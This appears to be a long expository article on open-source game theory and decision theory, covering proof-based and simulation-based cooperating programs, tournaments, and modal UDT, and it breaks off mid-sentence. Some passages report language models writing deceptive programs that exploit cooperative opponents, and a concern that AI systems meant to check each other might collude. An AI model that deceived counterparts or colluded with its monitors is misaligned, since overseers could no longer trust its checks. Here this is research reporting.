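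Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives two other designs for three agents. In the first, A cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that A cooperates, then B and C cooperate", and B and C follow the corresponding rule. This also leads to cooperation, but the proof has to add the agents to the group one at a time. The second design has a shared process X, which activates if PA proves "if PA proves that X activates, then everyone cooperates". Each agent cooperates if PA proves that X activates. This makes the proof very short, but Payor warns that a group that delegates its checking to a single process is easier to manipulate when that process does not check reliably.

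### What "three times shorter" measures

According to Critch, the lemma shortens proofs of group cooperation from about 18 lines of logic to about 6. The longer figure includes the proof of Löb's theorem. This is consistent with the FairBot case, where Löb's theorem takes 12 lines to prove and the cooperation of two different FairBots takes another 5. A proof that cites Löb's theorem needs only those 5 lines, so the lemma mainly helps readers who want to follow the whole argument from first principles.

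Counting lines is also a poor way to measure proof length for a program that limits it, since a single line can contain a very long sentence. When a commenter asked about limited searches, Critch conjectured that x should have a proof of medium length if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "some long proof shows that x holds if x has a short proof". He said he had not yet written out the calculations.

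Payor had hoped that his constructions would generalise to cases that Löb's theorem doesn't cover. While writing them up, he noticed that the same technique also proves Löb's theorem. Assume □φ → φ, and let X be a sentence equivalent to □(X → φ). If X holds, then so does □X, because X is itself a claim of provability. PA then proves both X → φ and X, so it proves φ, and φ follows by the assumption. X is thus another version of the auxiliary sentence, and the argument again needs □X → □□X. Payor wrote that he was now confused about why his approach should be more general. In a later edit he said he did think his constructions were better founded than those based on Löb's theorem, but had no good account of why.

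### The same behaviour as FairBot

With two players, a *Payor agent* cooperates if and only if PA proves "if PA proves that this agent cooperates, then its opponent cooperates". With A and B for the two players' cooperation, the definition is:

A ↔ □(□A → B)

Without the inner box, this would be the definition of CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Payor added the box because an opponent that reads source code, such as FairBot, responds to what it can prove about an agent. FairBot's definition contains □A → B, so PA proves this implication immediately and the Payor agent cooperates. PA can verify that the Payor agent cooperates, so FairBot finds a proof and cooperates too. The argument takes only a few lines and does not require Löb's theorem.

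A comment under Critch's post shows that the Payor agent is also unexploitable:

1. A → □A. The agent cooperates only if it finds a proof, and PA can confirm that the proof exists.
2. A → □(□A → B). One half of the definition.
3. A → □B. Line 1 also gives □□A, and distribution combines this with line 2.
4. □B → A. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so the agent cooperates.

Lines 3 and 4 give A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. So the Payor agent acts as FairBot does in every match between modal agents, and Payor's lemma gives a new proof of cooperation but no new behaviour. Lines 1 and 3 use the rule □φ → □□φ. The lemma establishes cooperation without this rule, but this proof of safety needs it.

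The match against DefectBot shows why safety needs a separate argument. DefectBot never cooperates, so the sentence the Payor agent tries to prove reduces to "PA does not prove that this agent cooperates". This sentence is true. If PA proved it, the agent would cooperate and get 0. But PA would then also prove that the agent cooperates, making the sentence false. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove a false sentence, so the search fails, the agent defects and both players get 1.

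As with FairBot, PA cannot prove that the agent defects in this match, so another program that has to verify such a defection still needs PA+1, even with Payor's lemma.

### Attempts at a Payor-style PrudentBot

The Payor agent considers what its opponent does if the agent provably cooperates. A natural way to add prudence is to consider also what the opponent does if the agent provably *defects*. This would replace PrudentBot's test against DefectBot with a question about the present match. The agent would cooperate if PA proves both of these sentences:

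- If PA proves that this agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates.
- If PA proves that this agent defects, the opponent defects.

This agent defects against everyone. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both that the agent cooperates and that it defects. The two sentences would then require the opponent to do both, which is impossible. Together they therefore imply that PA is consistent, but a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. The agent gets 3 against CooperateBot but only 1 against FairBot and its own copy.

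One might repair this by using PA+1 to prove the second sentence, as Barasz and colleagues did for PrudentBot. But then every opponent passes the second test. The agent defects only if one of its searches fails, and PA+1 proves that PA never proves such a failure. PA+1 therefore proves that the condition "if PA proves that this agent defects" is never met, and so proves the second sentence for every opponent. Since only the first test can fail, the repaired agent behaves like FairBot and cooperates with CooperateBot.

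No other version of this idea can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that no modal agent of rank 0 can do both, and an agent that considers only the present match has rank 0. This holds even if the agent's definition mentions its own action, because the fixed-point theorem lets one eliminate that reference. A Payor-style PrudentBot would therefore also need to consider its opponent's match against a third agent.

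### Probability in place of proof

Real agents are rarely certain, so it would be useful to replace "PA proves x" with "x is very probable". Löb's theorem no longer holds after this change. Demski's intuitive explanation is that people can be confident that their beliefs about x are accurate without thinking that x is likely.

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, proposed a probabilistic version of the lemma that might still hold. Let B(x) mean that x has a probability above some fixed threshold c. The ordinary distribution rule fails for B. If a → b and a each have probability above 0.9, b is only guaranteed a probability above 0.8. In general, the bound falls from c to 2c − 1, and repeated use of the rule would lower it further.

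Payor's lemma uses distribution only once, to get from line 1 to line 2. Because line 1 is a theorem, it is enough to have the weaker rule that if the system proves x → y, it also proves B(x) → B(y). This rule is plausible because y should be at least as probable as x whenever x provably implies y. With this rule and necessitation, the six-line proof still works with B in place of □.

Demski labelled the result "too good to be true?" and did not regard it as final. The system reasons about its own probabilities, so it can form paradoxical sentences, such as "this sentence has probability below 0.5". His two assumptions are trivially consistent, since a system could assign probability 1 to everything, but he did not know whether they are consistent together with the other ordinary laws of probability.

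Kumar argued that a probabilistic logic published by Paul Christiano in 2012 satisfies both rules. The three agents could then have different thresholds and would all cooperate according to the strictest one. The argument relies on a sentence having probability 1 exactly when the underlying theory proves it. Demski replied in a comment that this doesn't hold in Christiano's logic, where the sentence "this sentence has probability less than 1" must get probability 1 although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

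The question remains open. In 2025, Demski still had no decision procedure based on the probabilistic lemma. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility. Demski wants such a generalisation because cooperation through Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of the players' proof systems. For example, the standard PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA but not with one that uses PA+1, though anyone who trusts PA would presumably also trust PA+1.

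### Simulation with a random stop

A program can also avoid Löb's theorem by running its opponent instead of proving anything about it. Two programs that always simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld prevents this with the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which follows two rules:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate immediately.
- Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and copy its action.

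When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain contains exactly n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε. Its average length is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is 10 programs, and the chance of more than 50 is about 0.5%. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulates, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

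Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and each program further out corresponds to a later round. He uses the same method to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot versions of those games.

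To see whether defecting pays, suppose the opponent of an ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulated opponent defects, which has probability (1 − ε)q. It therefore cooperates with probability r = 1 − (1 − ε)q. Since the simulation and the actual run use independent random numbers, the opponent's expected payoff is:

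(1 − q) × 2r + q × (3r + 1 − r) = 2r + q = 2 + q(1 − 2(1 − ε))

The opponent gains q by defecting and loses 2(1 − ε)q because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates less often. The loss is at least as large as the gain when ε ≤ 1/2, so two ε-grounded FairBots with such an ε form a program equilibrium. If ε is 0.1, an opponent gets 1.2 by always defecting and 2 by cooperating.

The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and so gets 1 − ε on average instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. Like FairBot, the program always cooperates with CooperateBot and gives up the extra point it would get by defecting.

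### Which outcomes simulation can support

This design does not extend directly to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, new simulations can start faster than the random stops end them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that for ε below 1/2, the process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, this bound is one in nine.

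In their improved design, a program uses a sequence of random numbers to determine how many earlier rounds to look at. It then simulates all the players in those rounds, giving them shortened versions of the sequence so that their own simulations look back less far. The number of remaining rounds falls at every step, so the process ends. Many of the simulations are identical, and a program that stores and reuses their results has a finite average running time.

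If the players share a source of random numbers, these programs can support every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than their threat point. This covers nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as well as outcomes that require the players to randomise together.

Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are impossible. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

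- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, based on private random numbers. Each of the other two pirates runs a separate simulation and sees a defection with probability at most 3/4. They can punish pirate 1 with lawyers only if both hire one, and the probability that both see a defection is at most 9/16. Pirate 1's expected payoff is then at least 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66.

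With shared random numbers, both pirates could detect the defection and hire lawyers at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs in a broad class can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. The class consists of programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, and whose halting does not depend on what the others output.

The limit does not apply to games with *additively separable* payoffs, where each player's payoff is the sum of one contribution from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is such a game, since a player gets 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 point for defecting. The improved programs can therefore support every feasible pair of payoffs in which both are above 1, even without shared random numbers.

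Sometimes a different kind of simulation works better. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated player returns $4. Player 2 can then raise their expected payoff from $2 to $2.25 by returning $4 with probability 3/4 instead of always. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 does best by always returning $4. Simulation can therefore support at least one outcome that the improved programs cannot, but exactly which outcomes it can support is still an open question.

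### When a prover meets a simulator

Two players might choose robust programs that work by different methods. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that proof-based programs and ε-grounded FairBots can still cooperate. Let φ be the sentence that an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If PA proves φ, FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot.
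3. So PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

FairBot finds this proof, and both cooperate. Against CIMCIC, Löb's theorem is unnecessary. CIMCIC needs a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, and this follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code. Proofs in PA can handle the random choice by treating the random bits as an extra input and considering the two cases separately.

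PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, and the original PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1 + 2ε on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε.

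Any two of these four programs form a cooperative program equilibrium if θ is low enough. Oesterheld proves this for ε up to 2/3, with payoffs of 4 for temptation and 3 for mutual cooperation. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the limit on ε is again 1/2. CliqueBot is still incompatible with all four.

For simplicity, the note mostly ignores limits on proof length. An ε-grounded FairBot can only run an opponent that eventually stops, so in practice it would have to play against bounded FairBot.

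### Proof and simulation compared

FairBot must be able to reason about its opponent's code, whereas an ε-grounded FairBot only has to run it. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still simulate the network. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* uses simulation for a similar reason, describing proofs about arbitrary programs as beyond its writer's skill. It also notes that an ε-grounded FairBot can take a long time to run.

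How much computation simulation takes depends on the opponent. When an ε-grounded FairBot plays against its own copy, the chain of simulations contains 1/ε programs on average, and each step needs little computation. Against bounded FairBot, it usually has to run the opponent's entire proof search. The computation this takes depends on how long the proof is and how well the program chooses where to look.

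A proof also gives a stronger guarantee than a simulation. If FairBot proves that its opponent cooperates, the opponent will certainly cooperate. A simulation shows only one run of a program that may behave differently next time, so an opponent that defects with probability q escapes detection in a single simulation with probability 1 − q. This does not make defection profitable in the Prisoner's Dilemma when ε ≤ 1/2, but in the game with the $3 a single simulation is not enough.

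The ε-grounded FairBot also needs randomness, because two copies that never stopped at random would simulate each other forever. FairBot, the Payor agent and the three agents that cooperate by Payor's lemma need no random numbers.

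## Tournaments and experiments with programs that read each other

### The 2013 tournament

In the summer of 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that receive each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp in which programs are lists that other programs can easily take apart. Every program played every other program once, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and had ten seconds to answer. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The program with the highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

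Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner, Margaret Sy's program, defected 80% of the time. The average score was 29.4 points. Each program played 20 matches, so if all 21 had always cooperated, each would have scored 40 points, one more than the winner did.

Luck had a large effect on these scores. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader reran the tournament 100 times, which changed the ranking of the top programs.

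| Entrant | What the program did | Tournament | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Mimicked opponents that passed an extra check | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected with probability 0.8 | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50:50 | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50:50 | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

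The two programs that did best in the reruns hardly cooperated either. The rules had included a sample entry that cooperated with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Quinn's program met this condition by cooperating with CooperateBot, but it defected against everyone else after waiting nine seconds. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. The delay did not raise Quinn's own score in the match and only lowered a rival's total, which helps a player trying to win a prize for the highest total but not one who cares only about the payoffs in the table. Several readers objected to the prize for this reason.

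selbram's program was meant to cooperate. It copied the action of opponents that simulated it properly and defected against the rest, including CooperateBots and random programs. selbram had expected many similar entries and a good deal of mutual cooperation. In the original tournament, the program found no suitable partner and defected in all 20 matches.

### Why random programs did well

The entrants who analysed their opponents ran them or inspected their source code. None described searching for proofs. Somebody had raised the idea before the deadline, but such a submission would have needed a theorem prover that could reason about itself and the opponent's prover within ten seconds.

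Simulation was much more popular. In the discussion before the deadline, one participant posted MimicBot, the design that Oesterheld later published as the ε-grounded FairBot. Others wrote variants, and some participants tried to exploit them. BloodyShrimp's program, for example, checked whether an opponent's code changed length between simulations, because many mimics gave their opponents an altered copy of themselves.

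An entrant called nshepperd wrote the program closest to PrudentBot, using simulation instead of proof. nshepperd originally planned for it to cooperate with programs that cooperated in return and defected against DefectBot, but dropped the second condition because exploiting CooperateBot would have made some other programs defect against it. This looked like a mistake afterwards, because the tournament included three CooperateBots it could have exploited. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, and it finished with 25 points.

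A random program can beat a simulator, because the simulated run may cooperate while the real one defects. But against a good mimic, random defection scores worse on average than cooperation. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with a very small ε, a program that defects with probability q scores about 2 − q, so the winner, which defected with probability 80%, would score about 1.2 per match, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against CooperateBot, the same program scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Random play did well in 2013 because the field contained several programs that were easy to exploit and few that successfully made their cooperation conditional.

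One reader suggested a tournament with several generations, in which programs would have to do well against other successful programs. Later researchers have used this idea with programs written by language models and with programs that search for proofs.

### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand strategies written as code. They gave twelve models the Python source of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In some versions of the test, the researchers removed the comments and replaced informative names with meaningless ones.

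OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 88.0% correct when only the class names were hidden and 84.2% when nearly every name was meaningless. Mistral Small, a weaker model, got 40.2% on the original code when it had to answer immediately and 79.7% when it could reason step by step first. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

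The opponent in this test always cooperates, so a model can trace the strategy's code from beginning to end. The test therefore leaves out the difficulty that Löb's theorem resolves, which arises when each program's action depends on its prediction of the other's.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a single model, Kimi-K2, write programs for two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so each player earned 30 points if both always cooperated and 10 if both always defected. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid. A player gains one point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses two when the opponent collects a coin of that colour.

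Each program received its opponent's code when it ran. After each game, the model saw the opponent's last program and the history of play, and wrote a new program. There were ten such rounds of programming in each run, and ten runs for each pairing. The model worked under one of three instructions:

- **Selfish:** maximise your score.
- **Cooperative:** maximise your score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
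- **Deceptive:** maximise your score, using deception where it helps.

GPT-4o classified the resulting programs. Those written under the cooperative instruction mostly defended against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied its logic directly. The deceptive instruction produced the most attempts at exploitation and nearly all the feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. Selfish programs mixed defence and exploitation. In the Coin Game, one deceptive program tried each of its possible moves, assumed that the opponent would reply greedily, and chose the move with the best result.

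Selfish and deceptive programs exploited cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call this exploitation "moderate", but their main text gives no rates for exploitation or cooperation. All three types of program generally scored highest against cooperative opponents.

The programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first round of programming and much less afterwards. The model still kept adapting to its opponent, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of the game. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when the players cannot read each other's code, so the cooperation in this experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium.

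To see which types would survive, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used *replicator dynamics*, a model in which a type's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Selfish programs took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable. They describe such end states as approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better, and they compared only three instructions given to one model.

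None of these results relied on formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention formal verification as an attraction of games between programs, but leave open whether code written by language models could be formally verified.

### A population of programs that search for proofs

Duclaux and colleagues apply replicator dynamics to proof-based programs. They don't need to run any proof searches, because they have already proved the outcome of each match or shown which open question it depends on. When every program reads its opponent's exact code, they find cooperative equilibria that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma lacks, and the dynamics can lead a population to them. They regard this partly as a warning, because in their intended application the players are AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, and mutual cooperation represents collusion.

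A population of only three programs shows how cooperation can spread. Let f, c and d be the shares of DupocBot (the bounded FairBot), CooperateBot and DefectBot, with DupocBot's limit on proof length large enough for it to cooperate with its copies. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average payoffs are:

- DupocBot: 2 − d
- CooperateBot: 2 − 2d
- DefectBot: 1 + 2c

DupocBot earns f − c more than DefectBot, so its share grows relative to DefectBot's exactly when DupocBots outnumber CooperateBots. It also earns d more than CooperateBot, so its share grows relative to CooperateBot's as long as any DefectBots remain.

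Suppose the population starts with many CooperateBots and few DupocBots. Defectors do well at first by exploiting the CooperateBots, which makes CooperateBots rarer relative to DupocBots. Eventually DupocBots outnumber CooperateBots and start to displace the defectors. The population approaches full cooperation from any starting shares, provided that all three programs are present. CooperateBots can survive, because nothing selects against them once the defectors are gone, but DupocBots make up more than half of the final population.

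The result depends on which programs are in the library. Without DupocBot, DefectBot always earns one point more than CooperateBot and takes over. If the library contains only DupocBot and CliqueBot, each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other, so whichever starts with the larger share takes over. Once one has taken over, every match ends in mutual cooperation, but when the two have equal shares, half of all matches end in mutual defection.

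Undecided matches matter too. As described earlier, nobody knows whether bounded PrudentBot can find the proof it needs to cooperate with DupocBot and with its own copies. Suppose one adds it to the population of three:

- **If the proof is too long,** PrudentBot behaves exactly like DefectBot against all four programs. It therefore disappears along with the defectors.
- **If the proof fits,** PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with itself while exploiting CooperateBot. The CooperateBots then disappear, and the final population consists of DupocBots and PrudentBots.

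The population ends in full cooperation either way, but the programs that remain depend on an assumption about the length of one proof. So it matters that Duclaux and colleagues repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption about undecided proofs.

### Agents that learn by adjusting numbers

Programmers choose the rules of a program like DupocBot. A neural network instead has a long list of numerical parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple version of the program game for agents of this kind. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −B and B, and player 1 cooperates with probability

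p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The formula for player 2's probability p₂ is the same, with the two numbers exchanged. The constant γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter, so if γ is 0, neither player responds to it.

Each player repeatedly changes its own number in the direction that increases its own payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 2p₂ − p₁. Suppose both numbers start at 0 and player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount δ. This raises p₁ by about δ/4 and p₂ by about γδ/4, so player 1's expected payoff changes by about (2γ − 1)δ/4. Selfish learning therefore first moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2 and towards defection if γ is below 1/2.

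Todorov and colleagues prove this for symmetric games with two actions in general. With T for temptation, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the sucker's payoff, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

provided that the denominator is positive. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 3/7. Their simulations of four standard games closely match the formula.

Learning can move towards cooperation even if mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Suppose B is 5 and γ is 0.6. From the middle, both players move towards θ = 5, where they cooperate almost all the time and get about 2 each. But if player 1 jumps to −5, it cooperates with probability 0.12 while player 2 still cooperates with probability 0.88, and player 1 gets about 2.64. If γ is 1, both players cooperate with probability 0.5 after the same jump, and player 1 gets only 1.5. Todorov and colleagues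 therefore test equilibria separately, by holding one player at the boundary and checking every value available to the other.

They also replace the formula with a small neural network and let training adjust how strongly each player responds to the other. The players learn to cooperate when that response starts above the threshold, but not reliably when it starts at zero, even though the network can represent the cooperative solution.

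This is the more informative result for learned agents, because in the simple version the researchers fix γ in advance. No player in that version can ignore its opponent completely, as DefectBot does. With γ = 1, a player facing θ = 5 cannot even lower its probability of cooperation below one half. Real agents would have to acquire a conditional response and keep it while other agents tried to exploit it. The model also gives each player full access to the other's parameter and involves no proofs.

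### Putting a proof search to the test

None of these results are evidence for or against the theorems. Random play won the 2013 tournament without facing any program that searched for proofs, so the tournament did not test whether two FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study such programs, but their population model takes the outcomes of the proof searches as given.

An experiment could test whether the theorems' assumptions hold for programs that people or language models actually write. The code has to be clear enough to reason about, and the search has to find the proof in a reasonable time. Critch, Dennis and Russell list as their fourth open problem whether two DupocBots with heuristic proof search can cooperate on an ordinary computer. Neither the 2013 tournament nor the later experiments attempted this.

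A reader of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* proposed a format in which each program would come with machine-checkable proofs of claims about itself. The organisers would check the proofs, so opponents could rely on the claims without analysing the code. The reader worried that entrants would have to agree beforehand on the exact wording of claims that refer to each other, which would bring back CliqueBot's problem.

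The proof that two different FairBots cooperate suggests a way around this. Each author would only have to certify that their program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Two such certificates together supply the first line of the FairBot proof, and the remaining lines are the same for every pair. If proof length is limited, the certificates would also have to state how long a proof each program can find. Lean could do the checking, and Duclaux and colleagues suggest that its results could also serve as a reward signal for training AI systems to find proofs.

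## An agent that solves Newcomb's problem by searching for proofs

FairBot's programmer decides in advance that cooperation is desirable and writes this into the rule. Two FairBots would still cooperate if each got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. A more general agent would start with only a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and work out what to do. Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, designed agents of this kind in 2010 and 2011 as mathematical versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). They read a program that describes their whole situation, including themselves, and look for proofs of what follows from each action.

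### The universe as a program

Let U() be the program for the situation and A() the agent's program. Neither takes any input. U() runs A() wherever the agent's choice matters and returns the agent's utility. For Newcomb's problem, let A() return 1 if the agent takes only the opaque box and 2 if it takes both:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # prediction
    if A() == 1:                          # choice
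        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor simulates the agent, A(), by running its code. A() is deterministic, so the simulation and the real run give the same answer and the prediction is always right.

The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". Two of them are easy to prove:

- Suppose A() = 1. The first run returns 1, so the opaque box contains 1,000,000. The second run also returns 1, so U() returns the contents of that box. Therefore A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.
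- Suppose A() = 2. The first run returns 2, so the opaque box is empty. The second run also returns 2, so U() returns 0 + 1,000. Therefore A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

Both proofs use only the code of U() and the fact that A() always gives the same answer. The agent compares the two results and takes one box.

Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, calls such a pair of implications a "moral argument" for taking one box. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010), he points out that U() has no parameter for the agent to set. Its code alone determines its output, so the agent is choosing the value of a constant.

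The agent also has to discover what depends on its choice. In one of Nesov's examples, the predictor runs a different program, P(), which gives the same output as A() but does not otherwise resemble it. An agent that can prove P() = A() derives the same two implications as before, with one extra step, whereas an agent that only looked for copies of its own code would overlook the prediction.

### Why a false premise does no harm

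Only one of the two implications has a true premise. If the agent takes one box, A() = 2 is false, so any implication with that premise is true, including both "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5,000,000". An agent that proved the second of these would take both boxes, expecting five million.

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) presents the first version of the agent, which searches all proofs up to a fixed length and takes the action with the highest proved utility. Suppose that the proof system is sound and the limit is long enough for the two easy proofs. Whichever action the agent takes, it has proved that taking this action implies U() = u, where u is the highest utility it found. Taking the action makes the premise true, so U() returns u. The proof about taking one box guarantees that u is at least 1,000,000, and U() returns that much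 only if A() = 1, so the agent takes one box.

So the five-million sentence has no proof within the limit. If it had one, the agent would take both boxes and get 1,000, and a sound system would have proved something false.

The length limit is still unsatisfactory. Slepnev later called it a "magic constant" because nothing in U() determines it. An agent without a limit could stop searching as soon as it found one utility for each action, but it might then stop at a *spurious proof*, a valid proof of "if I do a, I get u", where the statement is true only because the agent does not do a. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice this danger, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

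### An agent that contradicts any prediction

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) both removes the limit and prevents spurious proofs. It gives the agent a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of φ stops if and only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether φ is provable without searching for the proof itself. No such device can be built, so the model is only a way to study what the agent should do.

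Let S be a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (PA). The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is an action without such a proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe" and credits the basic idea of the model to Nesov and himself. Suppose S proved that the agent does not take one box. By step 1, the agent would then take one box, so S would have proved something false. The same argument applies to taking both boxes. So if S is sound, it cannot rule out either action. Nor can it prove which action the agent takes, because a proof that the agent takes one box would also prove that it does not take both.

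If S is sound, step 1 never chooses the agent's action. It matters only because its presence in the code prevents S from proving what the agent will do.

This is enough to exclude spurious proofs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose S proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. S also proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000, and U() cannot return both numbers, so S would prove A() ≠ 1, which a sound system cannot do. Each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, and the agent takes one box.

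We can conclude this because we assume that S is sound. S cannot prove its own soundness, so we cannot complete this argument within S to prove what the agent does. Soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency. Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S "inconsistent", then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's comment.

The model also gives a precise sense in which the agent's choice is optimal, even though the universe is deterministic and only one action happens. If S proves a utility for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest proven utility. Otherwise the agent fails at step 2, so the result covers only universes simple enough for S to prove these utilities.

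### The same agent in provability logic

Slepnev later restated the agent in GL, the logic of provability, where a computer can work out its choices without an oracle. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains the translation from programs to formulas. Let p mean "the agent takes one box" and m mean "the agent gets the million". In the simplest version, the agent takes one box if PA proves that this leads to the million, and otherwise takes both. The two programs become two equivalences:

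- m ↔ p, from the code of U()
- p ↔ □(p → m), from the code of A()

Replacing m with p in the second line gives p ↔ □(p → p). PA proves p → p, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes one box.

The agent's formula can refer to the universe only inside a box, because the agent can prove things about U() but cannot run it. If A() ran U(), U() would run A() again, and the loop would never end. The universe's formula can refer to the agent outside a box, because U() does run A(). By the modal fixed-point theorem, any agent and universe that meet these conditions have exactly one outcome.

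When there are more actions and outcomes, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action. This agent is called *modal UDT*.

Modal UDT does not need the rule about contradicting predictions. In the version with two outcomes, PA proves in advance that the agent takes one box. PA therefore also proves every sentence that begins "if the agent takes both boxes", including spurious ones. These spurious sentences do no harm, because the agent looks for proofs of the best outcome first and acts on the first proof it finds. Its action makes the "if" part of the proved sentence true, so if PA is sound, the agent gets the outcome in the "then" part.

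Newcomb's payoff table has four amounts, and the agent reasons differently if it considers them all. The largest, 1,001,000, would require it to take one box when the predictor runs it and both when it chooses. The formula for this outcome is p ∧ ¬p, which is a contradiction. The agent now checks three sentences in order:

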